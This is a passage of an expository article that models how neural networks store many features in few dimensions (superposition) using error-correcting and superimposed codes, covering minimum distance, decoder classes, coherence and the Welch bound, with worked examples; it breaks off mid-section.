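# Error-correcting codes as a model of how neural networks store many features in few dimensions

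## What features, feature directions and error-correcting codes are

An error-correcting code is a set of sequences, called codewords, that differ from one another in enough places that a receiver can tell which one the sender meant even after some symbols have changed. Engineers worked out the theory around 1950 for noisy communication lines and for computers that made occasional mistakes. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have since used these codes to model how a network can represent many more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with. In the model, each property corresponds to a codeword, interference from other properties present at the same time corresponds to noise, and detecting whether a property is present corresponds to decoding.

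### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a vector h in d-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". A stricter definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of the vocabulary used here: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though without a strong commitment to it. The first is too broad because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature, when it looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car".

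The usual working assumption is that each feature i has its own *feature direction*, a vector w_i of length one, which the network adds to the activations when the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". If n features have values x_1 to x_n, with zero meaning absent, then

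h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n = Σ x_i w_i.

To read feature i back out, take the inner product of h with w_i, written ⟨w_i, h⟩, which measures how far h extends along that direction. Because w_i has length one, the reading splits into two parts:

⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

The first part is the signal. The second part, the sum over all the other features, is the *interference*. It is zero if the directions are all perpendicular, but a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In a network with more features than dimensions, some directions must therefore overlap, which is called *superposition*.

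The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, that a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance, because overlapping directions that no decoder can separate store nothing useful. It also states the definition in terms of directions rather than neurons, because a neuron can respond to two features that don't interfere with each other. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere.

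Superposition is workable partly because the number of directions that can be *almost* perpendicular in d dimensions grows exponentially with d, even though only d can be exactly perpendicular. It also depends on *sparsity*, which means that most features are absent from most inputs. For example, most sentences are not in French and do not mention a dog. The set of features active on a given input is called the *support*. If the support contains only k of the n features, at most k terms contribute to the interference, however large n is.

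Shi and colleagues place three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has an inner product of −1/2. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, recovering the input exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU gives the correct pair at half strength. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often features occur together.

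Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without help. They generated artificial inputs x with n features, each equal to zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their network first compresses x to d numbers by a matrix W, so that h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of biases, one per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², in which the weight I_i expresses how important feature i is. Nothing here forces the columns to have length one, and a column that shrinks to zero means that the network has dropped the feature.

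With five features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three when features were dense. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their unit vectors have a positive inner product of about 0.31, and a ReLU alone no longer removes the interference. Adding a bias of −0.31 removes it when a single feature is active at full strength, but also shrinks the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. Without the ReLU, the same network did not use superposition at any sparsity, and kept only the d most important features.

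The nonlinearity's contribution is clearest in the smallest possible case, two features stored in one number h, which Shi and colleagues solve exactly. Feature 1 adds 1 to h, feature 2 subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability p. A readout that takes the positive part of h for feature 1 and the negative part for feature 2 errs only when both features are present and cancel. At p = 0.05, this readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature, and that share approaches 100% as p falls. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are.

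### Codewords and the distances between them

In the standard picture from coding theory, described in the textbook chapter *Error-Detecting and Correcting Codes*, an encoder turns a message into a *codeword*, noise corrupts the codeword in transit, and a decoder receives the corrupted word and returns either a message or an error. The set of all codewords is the *codebook*. *Coding Theory and Applications* (Mazumdar, 2017) gives the three-bit repetition code as a simple example. This code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and the decoder takes a majority vote, so 010 is decoded as 0.

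Majority voting is a special case of decoding a word by choosing the nearest codeword. The *Hamming distance* between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. The word 010 is at distance 1 from 000 and distance 2 from 111, so the vote picks 000. The *minimum distance* of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords, here 3, and the *decoding radius* is half of that, here 1.5. Any error smaller than the radius leaves the right codeword nearest. This code therefore corrects one flipped bit, but two flipped bits produce a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

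This protection requires sending extra bits. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, or log₂ M / L for a code with M codewords of length L. The repetition code has a rate of only 1/3.

A slightly larger code does better. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, came to the subject through large computing machines, which had to carry out very many operations without a single error in the result. The (7,4) code that bears his name sends four message bits, c_1 to c_4, followed by three check bits, c_5 to c_7. The sender chooses the check bits so that three sums are even:

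- c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_5
- c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_6
- c_1 + c_3 + c_4 + c_7

For instance, the message 1000 becomes 1000101. Any two of the sixteen codewords differ in at least three positions, so the decoding radius is again 1.5 and the code corrects one flipped bit. But the rate is now 4/7 instead of 1/3.

Suppose the third bit of 1000101 flips in transit and 1010101 arrives. All three sums are now odd. Only c_3 appears in all three, so the decoder flips it back. The method works for any single error because each of the seven positions appears in a different combination of the sums. Each of the 16 codewords, together with its seven neighbours one flip away, accounts for 8 words, and 16 × 8 = 128, the total number of seven-bit words. Every possible word is therefore within one flip of exactly one codeword. A nearest-codeword decoder for this code always returns a codeword, but after two errors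 it returns the wrong one.

The Hamming code is a *linear code*, meaning that the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. Adding 1000101 and 0100110 position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 1100011, which also satisfies the three conditions. Feature vectors, by contrast, combine in h by ordinary addition, where 1 + 1 = 2. *A Look at Some Nicely Behaved Codes* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2014) introduces linear codes by explaining that they are easier to store, since a few equations are enough to specify one. Storing an arbitrary code requires writing out every codeword, which takes 112 bits for a code of this size, and the number of codewords doubles with every further message bit.

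A *random codebook* is the opposite extreme. Its codewords are drawn independently, with no algebraic relation between them, so it has no short description and no structure that would make decoding faster. Random codes can nevertheless correct errors nearly as well as any code can, as Claude Shannon showed in the 1948 proof that helped found the field. The lecture notes *Introduction to Coding Theory* trace a lasting division in the field to Hamming and Shannon. Hamming's approach, built on minimum distance, suits worst-case errors, while Shannon's suits errors that follow a probability distribution. Interference fits neither case neatly, because nobody chooses it to do harm, but the features of real text don't occur together at random either.

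### Where the comparison came from

In its simplest version, the coding model of superposition treats the feature directions w_1 to w_n as the codebook. Ordinary distance in d dimensions replaces Hamming distance, interference is the noise, and the *readout* (usually an inner product, a bias and a nonlinearity) is the decoder. The codewords could also be chosen differently, for example with one for each set of active features. The comparison grew out of several largely separate lines of work.

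Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective*, treated the firing pattern of a group of biological neurons as a binary word, with 1 for each neuron that fires and 0 for each that does not. The ideal response to a stimulus is the codeword, and the actual, noisy response is the received word. They studied neurons that each respond to one region of a space of stimuli, such as place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. These neurons' codes are highly redundant, but in simulations they corrected errors worse than random codes of the same length, size and sparsity, and matched them only when a small error in the decoded stimulus counted as acceptable. Unlike the random codes, they gave similar codewords to similar stimuli, which suggests that a representation can serve purposes other than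 resisting noise.

In *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* (2019), Chaudhuri and Fiete asked whether a network could do its own decoding. A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory whose neurons update one at a time until the network reaches a stable state, ideally the stored pattern nearest to where it began. With N neurons it can hold only about N arbitrary patterns. A good code has exponentially many codewords but relies on a separate decoder, whose computation isn't counted. Chaudhuri and Fiete first built a network whose stable states were exactly the sixteen codewords of the (7,4) Hamming code. It failed to decode reliably because no neuron received enough information to identify the wrong bit, so from a state one flip away from a codeword, the updates could just as easily lead to a different codeword two flips away. They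 then used codes based on expander graphs, which are sparse graphs in which every small group of neurons connects to an unusually large number of parity checks. This network had exponentially many stable states and recovered the correct one after errors in a fixed fraction of the neurons. The failed attempt is more relevant here because it shows that a simple decoder may be unable to use the distance between codewords, even when they are well separated.

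In 2022, Elhage and colleagues compared their toy models with compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Recovering n values of which at most k are nonzero takes a number of measurements that grows as k log(n/k), so in principle d dimensions could hold far more than d features. They noted that compressed sensing can run a full optimisation to find the answer, while their network has only one linear map and one nonlinearity, so the theory gives an upper limit on how many features the network can store, not a prediction of how many it will. The network also learns its own W and may leave unimportant features out. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, k grows along with n, and the upper limit becomes proportional to d, with a larger multiple for sparser features.

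Researchers began to discuss error correction in the stricter sense when they asked how a network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of its inputs with far fewer neurons than outputs, and concluded that removing small errors during the computation is critical to such schemes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) borrows more of the language of coding, describing superposition as "feature channel coding" with codes that overlap. Most recently, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the requirement into a measurable prediction that a network that corrects interference should respond more strongly to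 individual feature directions than to mixtures of them.

A *mixture* here is a vector that points between two or more feature directions, and its length matters. If two feature directions w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular and both features are fully active, h is the sum w_1 + w_2, which gives a reading of 1 on each. If the sum is rescaled to unit length, the length of a single feature direction, both readings drop to about 0.71. Interference from many features similarly produces a vector that leans slightly towards many directions at once. A purely linear reading cannot suppress a mixture while passing the pure directions at full strength, because its response to the mixture is a weighted sum of its responses to the parts. Which properties of a codebook and its decoder let a network detect single features and ignore mixtures of them?

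## Deciding what counts as a codeword

We can't answer that question until we decide what the codewords are. If each feature direction is a codeword, then w_1 + w_2 is a corrupted word, and a good decoder should reject or repair it. But a French sentence about a dog should produce exactly that vector, and a network that repaired it would lose one of the two features. We can set up the model in three ways, each of which treats the sum differently. Taking the codebook from one and the noise or the decoder from another is an easy mistake.

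### Each feature direction is a codeword

In the simplest version, the n feature directions are the codebook and interference is the noise. The decoder processes one feature at a time and classifies it as active if its reading exceeds the activation threshold.

A layer with d = 1,000 dimensions might store n = 10,000 features, of which k = 13 are active. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Thirteen such overlaps, some positive and some negative, partly cancel, leaving interference of order √(k/d). *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for a single reading. Here it is about 0.11, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature.

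Unlike the hiss on a telephone line, this noise grows with the signal, since doubling the value of every feature doubles the interference as well. The essay *Some costs of superposition* points out a consequence for features that come in degrees. The readout can only tell apart values that differ by more than the interference, so a feature ranging from 0 to 1 has room for about nine levels in our example, and for fewer if more features are active. (The essay's own estimate of the interference is too high. As commenters noted, it treats a bound on the worst pair of directions as if it described a typical pair.)

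### Each permitted sum is a codeword

Alternatively, every sum of up to k feature directions can count as a codeword. The message is then the full set of active features, and w_1 + w_2 is itself a codeword. Since the other active features are part of the message, noise has to come from other sources, such as rounding or a component of the activations that no feature accounts for. The codebook is also much larger, with one codeword for every pattern of activity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) measures what a representation can express by the number of these patterns. With 10,000 features and at most 13 active, there are about 1.6 × 10⁴² patterns.

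The sums we permit matter as much as the directions we choose. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions in a plane from the previous section, which they label red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same vector. Allowing at most two active colours removes the ambiguity because salmon is no longer a codeword, but the layer then can't represent salmon.

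A decoder that rarely misreads any single feature can still often get the whole support wrong. Suppose that each of 10,000 readouts is wrong on one input in 10,000. Inputs then have one wrong feature on average, and if the errors were independent, the decoder would get the support wrong on 63% of inputs. In practice the errors aren't independent, because one bad reading can spoil several outputs at once. For a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, Li and colleagues found that getting every output right on almost every input took as little as half the dimensions needed to bring the average number of errors down to zero.

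Compressed sensing uses this codebook, since it recovers the whole of x from h = Wx, including the values. Its usual condition on W, the restricted isometry property, requires W to approximately preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. The difference between two vectors with k nonzero entries has at most 2k of them, so if W approximately preserves the lengths of vectors that sparse, the codewords for two inputs are about as far apart as the inputs themselves. Without outside noise, the recovery is exact, and the limit of nine levels disappears because it came from reading features one at a time.

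Sparse superposition codes, which Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph developed around 2010, also use this principle. The sender divides the columns of a random matrix into blocks, encodes the message by choosing one column from each block, and transmits the sum of the chosen columns. Barron and Joseph proved that these codes can approach the highest rate that Shannon's theory allows on a channel with Gaussian noise, so adding random directions together can be an efficient way to encode a message.

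### Each feature is a sender on a shared channel

People were combining codewords on purpose long before anyone looked for superposition in neural networks. Kautz and Singleton (1964) wrote *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* with card files in mind. A typical file described each document by 5 to 15 terms from a dictionary of 1,000 to 10,000, which is close to our example. Each term had a binary codeword, and the document's card carried the OR of its terms' codewords (a 1 wherever any of them has a 1) as notches along one edge. To search for a term, the user rested the stack on small bars raised at the positions of that term's notches. Cards with all of those notches stayed in place, and the bars lifted the rest. Sometimes a card had all of those notches because of other terms, so the search returned a document that didn't have the term. Librarians called this a "false drop", and it is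 the same problem as interference.

Kautz and Singleton distinguished two conditions on such a code, in which codewords are summed by bitwise OR. The weaker condition is that all sums of up to k codewords are different. The stronger is that no such sum covers a codeword that isn't part of it. Their codewords 1100, 0011 and 0110 meet the weaker condition for k = 2 but not the stronger one. The OR of 1100 and 0011 is 1111, which no other codeword or pair of codewords produces, but it covers 0110 because it has ones everywhere 0110 does. A decoder that considers whole sums therefore gets the right answer, while a decoder that checks 0110 on its own wrongly reports it as present, an error called a false drop. Using ordinary addition instead of OR doesn't prevent this error, because the inner product of 0110 with 1100 + 0011 is 2, the same as if 0110 were the only codeword present.

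They also suggested using these codes on crowded radio bands. Each user would have a permanent set of channels and transmit on all of them at once. As long as no more than k users were active, their transmissions would never happen to fill an inactive user's whole set, and the band would need no operator.

In *Superimposed Codes in R^n*, Ericson and Györfi (1988) moved the idea to real vectors and ordinary addition, and their setup very nearly describes a network layer. In the notation used here, each of n senders owns one unit vector in d dimensions. An active sender transmits its vector, an inactive one transmits zero, and at most k are active at a time. The receiver gets the sum, possibly with some disturbance, and must work out which senders were active. Ericson and Györfi require any two different sums of up to k vectors to lie at least a distance δ apart. This δ can never exceed 1,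 because a single sender's vector is at distance 1 from the zero vector, which is the sum when no sender is active. Two perpendicular feature directions are about 1.41 apart, so the minimum distance for the same set of directions depends on whether the codewords are the directions themselves or their sums.

On a shared channel, w_1 + w_2 is two messages that arrived together. The receiver can decode one message and treat the rest as noise, in which case the codewords are single directions, or it can decode all the messages jointly, in which case the codewords are sums. We can't determine which of these a network does just from the fact that its features share a channel.

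| | Each direction is a codeword | Each permitted sum is a codeword | Each feature is a sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Whether feature i is active | Which set of features is active | One message per feature: active or silent |
| Codebook size | n (10,000) | All sets of up to k features (about 1.6 × 10⁴²) | Two words per sender: w_i and zero |
| Noise | The other active features | Rounding, and anything that no feature accounts for | Disturbance on the channel, plus the other senders if the receiver decodes one at a time |
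| Decoder | One inner product and threshold per feature | A search for the sparse combination that best fits h | Either of these |
| w_1 + w_2 | A corrupted word | A valid word | Two messages |

The word "sum" has three meanings in the literature on shared channels, so results need to be read with care. Kautz and Singleton used OR, where 1 + 1 = 1, and Ericson and Györfi used ordinary addition. Ericson and Levenshtein (1994), in *Superimposed codes in the Hamming space*, used addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Modulo 2, the Hamming codewords 1000101 and 0100110 add up to a third codeword, 1100011, so a receiver can't tell whether the pair or that single codeword was sent. Ordinary addition gives 1100211, which can't be a single codeword because it contains a 2.

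Some guarantees do carry over. In *Superimposed codes for multiaccess binary adder channel*, Fan, Darnell and Honary (1995) proved that if every codeword has exactly *a* ones and no two share more than *b* of them, a receiver can separate any ordinary sum of fewer than *a*/*b* words. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For 1100, 0011 and 0110, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the proof covers only one word at a time, but every pair still has a different sum.

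### How a redundant code can save dimensions

Error-correcting codes make messages longer. The Hamming code in the previous section, for example, turns four bits into seven. The number of features that could be active in a layer is different from the amount of information the layer has to carry, so superposition does not necessarily shorten the message, even though it fits 10,000 features into 1,000 dimensions.

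To measure that information, count the possible supports. The number of ways to choose 13 features out of 10,000 is

10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,988 / 13!

The base-2 logarithm of the numerator is about 172.7 and that of 13! is about 32.5, so specifying the active set takes about 140 bits. That is 0.14 bits for each of the layer's 1,000 coordinates, a low rate even if each coordinate could hold only one bit. If each could take 256 distinguishable values, the layer could hold 8,000 bits, and the active set would use less than 2% of them. Real features would need fewer than 140 bits on average, because some tend to occur together, which makes the active set partly predictable. Recording the value of each active feature to four bits of precision would add another 52 bits.

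Superposition saves dimensions relative to an even more wasteful arrangement, one dimension per feature, which would spread the same 140 bits over 10,000 coordinates. It removes nine-tenths of these coordinates and still leaves plenty of redundancy for the decoder. This works only because the features are sparse. If each feature were active half the time, independently of the others, specifying which ones were active would take 10,000 bits, or ten for each of the remaining 1,000 coordinates. *Some costs of superposition* argues more generally that extra feature directions don't let a layer hold more information, and that the network can use them only if few features are active at once.

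Counting bits like this only makes sense if precision is limited. *Multiple Access Euclidean Channel* (Danev, Füredi and Ruszinkó, 2003) observes that a channel that adds real numbers has infinite capacity when there is no noise. In principle, a single real number could store all 10,000 features if feature i added 2⁻ⁱ to it, because its binary digits would show which features were active. But the last feature would add only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the slightest noise would erase it. The paper therefore limits each sender's vector to length 1 and requires a minimum distance δ between sums.

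These two requirements turn the count of supports into a minimum number of dimensions. Danev and colleagues show that at least half of all sums of k vectors lie within a distance 2√k of a common centre. If the sums are at least δ apart, balls of radius δ/2 around them can't overlap, and comparing volumes gives

½ · C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 4√k/δ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With k = 13 and δ = 1, the bracket is about 15.4, so each dimension can account for at most 3.9 bits. Naming the support then takes at least 36 dimensions. A layer with 1,000 is far above this limit.

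### How many dimensions each decoder needs

A layer may hold enough information to identify the support and still be useless to a decoder that is too simple to extract it. Shi and colleagues sort decoders into four classes:

- A *linear* decoder applies one fixed matrix and adds constants.
- A *linear decoder with a nonlinearity* then applies a function such as ReLU to each output separately. The readout of a single network layer has this form.
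- A *sparse-optimisation* decoder solves a new problem for every input. Basis pursuit, for example, looks among all x with Wx = h for the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value.
- An *unrestricted* decoder may be any function of h.

The earlier example of two features in one number, h = x_1 − x_2, shows how much the class of decoder matters. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 1/2 for each feature, because each feature supplies only half of the variance of h. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Even an unrestricted decoder can't distinguish both features being active from neither being active, since h is zero in both cases. Removing this ambiguity requires a codebook that excludes the case where both are active.

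With many features, the classes differ in how many dimensions they need. For linear decoders, Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues about a single matrix that must recover every feature to within a fixed error on every input with at most k active features, whose values may be positive or negative. The required dimension d grows at most as k² log n and, as long as k is no larger than about log n, at least as (k²/log k) log(n/k). Usually k overlaps of size 1/√d partly cancel and leave √(k/d), but for some sets of active features they all have the same sign and add up to k/√d. Keeping this worst-case sum below a fixed error requires d to grow as k².

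Binary superimposed codes have almost the same gap between their bounds, probably because both problems require each feature to be readable on its own, whatever other features are active. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) summarises a talk by Ugo Vaccaro that gives the best known bounds on the codes' length as (k²/log k) log n and k² log n.

Adding a nonlinearity doesn't by itself remove the need for d to grow as k². Shi and colleagues give no general width for this class, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive one for features that are either on or off, read by ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If the decoder has to recover every possible support, k can be at most of order √d, even when the directions are arranged as evenly as possible. If the support is random and the decoder is allowed to fail rarely, k can reach the order of d/log n, so d grows only as k log n. For this readout, most of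 the saving comes from allowing the decoder to fail on the worst supports.

Sparse optimisation does better and keeps the guarantee. With a suitable W, such as most random matrices, it exactly recovers every input when d grows as k log(n/k). However, a single layer can't run the optimisation.

Without noise, an unrestricted decoder can recover the input if no two permitted inputs produce the same h. That holds if any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which is possible in 2k dimensions, or 26 in our example. With noise, the sums must be separated by Danev and colleagues' minimum distance. For large n and k, the smallest possible d then lies between 2k log n/log k and 4k log n/log k. Ericson and Györfi had obtained the upper bound using random vectors with entries ±1/√d. *Weighted Superimposed Codes and Constrained Integer Compressed Sensing* (2008) obtains the same upper bound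 for Gaussian random vectors when each active vector may also have a whole-number weight of limited size.

Danev and colleagues also allow each sender a choice of s messages, which replaces log n with log(ns). Ten messages per sender would lengthen a code for 10,000 senders by only a quarter. A feature with ten levels is at a disadvantage because its levels all lie along one direction, whereas a sender can use ten unrelated vectors.

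| Decoder | What it must recover | Growth of d | n = 10,000, k = 13, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every input, to within a fixed error | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | Up to 1,560 |
| Linear with ReLU | Random supports, with rare failures | k log n | 120 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input, exactly | k log(n/k) | 86 |
| Unrestricted, with noise | Every support, with sums at least δ apart | k log n/log k | 47 |

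The last column uses natural logarithms. The omitted constants could change any of these figures by a factor of several, so they are only a guide to the relative number of dimensions needed. Still, a layer with 1,000 dimensions probably has too few for a linear decoder to guarantee every input, but more than enough for the other three cases. Whether a single layer can read its features reliably then depends on how often the unlucky supports occur in its actual inputs.

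## Computing minimum distance and decoding radius for feature directions

The growth rates above are achievable with well-chosen directions. A particular codebook, such as the columns of W in a trained network, may do worse, so we need a way to measure it. The easiest codebook to measure has each feature direction as a codeword.

### From inner products to a radius

The calculation takes four steps:

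1. Discard the columns of dropped features, whose length is close to zero. Divide every other column by its length.
2. Compute WᵀW, the matrix of all inner products ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. Its diagonal entries are all 1.
3. Find the largest entry off the diagonal, keeping the signs, so that 0.1 counts as larger than −0.5. Call it s.
4. The minimum distance is √(2 − 2s), and the decoding radius is half of that.

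The formula in step 4 comes from expanding the squared distance between two unit vectors:

‖w_i − w_j‖² = ‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖² − 2⟨w_i, w_j⟩ = 2 − 2⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

The closest pair of directions is the one with the largest inner product. Perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart, which gives a decoding radius of 0.71. Directions 60 degrees apart have an inner product of 0.5, a distance of 1 and a radius of 0.5. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs to compare, which takes a computer seconds.

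Step 1 discards the column lengths, but they still affect the readout. A feature whose column is half as long as the others gives half the reading but picks up just as much interference.

The codeword nearest to h belongs to the feature with the largest reading ⟨w_i, h⟩, because ‖h − w_i‖² = ‖h‖² + 1 − 2⟨w_i, h⟩ and only the last term depends on i. So if one feature is fully active and everything else in h adds up to a vector shorter than the decoding radius, that feature has the largest reading.

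This guarantee no longer holds once a second feature is fully active, because that feature adds a vector of length 1. The radius can't exceed 0.71 when there are at least two more features than dimensions, since some pair of directions is then at most 90 degrees apart. In our example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with 13 active, the other 12 features add a vector about 3.5 long, almost five times that limit. The readout can still work because the component of that vector along w_i is typically only about 0.11. The decoding radius protects against small errors in any direction, but we need the overlaps between feature directions to calculate how much other active features interfere.

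### Signed overlap and coherence

Two features with opposite directions have an inner product of −1 and lie 2 apart, the greatest distance possible between unit-vector codewords, but they cancel when both are fully active. A bound on interference therefore has to use the *coherence* μ, the largest absolute value among the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which is 1 for this pair.

If feature values lie between −1 and 1, then k active features can change the reading of an inactive one by at most kμ. Shi and colleagues describe one way to certify a linear readout, which is to choose directions that keep kμ below the error we can tolerate.

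A codebook with high coherence can still work well on most of its inputs. For example, a ReLU readout of two opposite features is wrong only when both are active. The bound kμ is also loose because it treats all k active features as overlapping with the inactive one as much as the worst pair in the codebook. The Babel function, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues take from work by Joel Tropp, is a finer measure. It adds up the k largest absolute overlaps of each feature and takes the largest total, which is never more than kμ and can be much less.

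### The smallest possible coherence

With more features than dimensions, the coherence can't be zero. The Welch bound sets a minimum:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

Shi and colleagues' proof adds up the squared entries of WᵀW in two ways. The matrix has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because W has only d rows. The sum of their squares is smallest when those d eigenvalues all equal n/d, so it is at least d × (n/d)² = n²/d. Because the matrix is symmetric, the sum of its squared eigenvalues equals the sum of its squared entries. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the squared overlaps. There are n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest must be at least that big too.

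A codebook reaches the bound only if the d nonzero eigenvalues are all equal and every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap. Such a codebook is called an *equiangular tight frame*. "Tight" means that the eigenvalues are equal, so the directions cover the space evenly and WWᵀ equals n/d times the identity matrix. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form a simple example with a coherence of 0.5. Six directions in three dimensions also form one if each points along a different line joining opposite corners of an icosahedron, which makes every overlap either 0.447 or −0.447.

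For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.030, but no codebook of this size reaches it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a theorem that if n > d + 1 and n ≠ 2d, then 1/μ must be an odd integer for any equiangular tight frame with real entries. Here 1/μ would have to be √1111, or about 33.3.

### Random directions

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.03, which is nearly the Welch bound, so they are close to the best possible on average. Their squared overlaps add up to about 100,000, compared with a minimum of 90,000 for any codebook of this size.

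The largest of 50 million random overlaps is much larger than the average. Cai and Jiang (2011) derived the behavior of the coherence of random directions as n and d grow in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*. When ln n is small compared with d, the coherence is close to 2√(ln n / d), which is 0.19 in our example. A more precise formula in the same paper gives a median of about 0.18. Both values are about six times the Welch bound, but a coherence this size reduces the distance between codewords only a little. With s = 0.19, the minimum distance is 1.27 and the decoding radius is 0.64, compared with 1.41 and 0.71 for perpendicular directions.

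For 13 active features, the bound kμ on worst-case interference is about 2.5. Adding up the 13 largest absolute overlaps of a typical feature gives a better estimate, about 1.4, but this is still more than the reading of 1 that a fully active feature produces on its own. Some sets of active features could therefore make an inactive feature look active, or the reverse, even though interference from a random set is usually only about 0.11.

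Squared error during training mostly reflects the average overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that interference in their linear model depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, while coherence depends only on the largest overlap. One badly placed pair among 50 million hardly changes the sum, so training on average error does little to separate that pair unless its features often occur together.

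The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. To see why, let t be the largest overlap we allow. Two random unit vectors have an absolute overlap above t with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/2). Since n directions form fewer than n²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs above t is less than n²e^(−dt²/2). If n is no more than e^(dt²/4), this expected number is below 1, so at least one choice of n directions has no such pair. Doubling d squares this limit on n, so with t = 0.2, we can fit at least about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000.

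Cai and Jiang give the exact limit of the coherence for n random directions in d dimensions. If n grows as e^(βd) for a fixed β, the coherence approaches √(1 − e^(−4β)), which is below 1. If n grows faster than exponentially in d, the coherence approaches 1, so some pair of directions becomes almost parallel.

When t is small, the exponential growth helps only if d is large. With t = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the same argument guarantees only 12 directions, although 1,000 perpendicular ones are available. It guarantees more than d directions only when d is above about 3,200. Algebraic codebooks can do better than random ones in these dimensions, as a later section explains.

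### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network, each direction has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 with each of the other two.

The largest signed overlap is 0.309, so the minimum distance is √(2 − 0.618) = 1.176 and the decoding radius is 0.588. The coherence is 0.809 because it is the largest overlap in absolute value, which includes the negative overlaps. Shi and colleagues observe that the pentagon is a tight frame, so its squared overlaps sum to 7.5, the smallest total possible for five directions in a plane. But the overlaps come in two sizes, so the pentagon isn't equiangular, and its coherence exceeds the Welch bound of 0.612.

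Number the directions in order around the circle, and suppose that features 1 and 3 are both fully active. Their directions lie 72 degrees on either side of w_2. The sideways parts cancel, and each contributes cos 72° along w_2, so

w_1 + w_3 = 2 cos 72° · w_2 = ((√5 − 1)/2) · w_2 ≈ 0.618 w_2.

Features 1 and 3 are active, but together they produce a vector that points exactly along the direction of feature 2, which is inactive. Feature 2 has a reading of 0.618, while features 1 and 3 each have a reading of 0.191, so no activation threshold can accept the two active features and reject the inactive one.

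The decoding radius doesn't prevent this error, because the sum is 0.382 away from w_2, within the radius of 0.588. A decoder that gives an output only within the radius would still report feature 2. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, no decoder can avoid the error, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.618 produces the same h.

### Distance between sums

To protect against this, we need the sums themselves to be far apart, as Ericson and Györfi required of their codes. The relevant quantity is the smallest value of

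‖Wx − Wx′‖

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′ that each have at most k active features. The simplest case is a feature that is either on, with value 1, or off.

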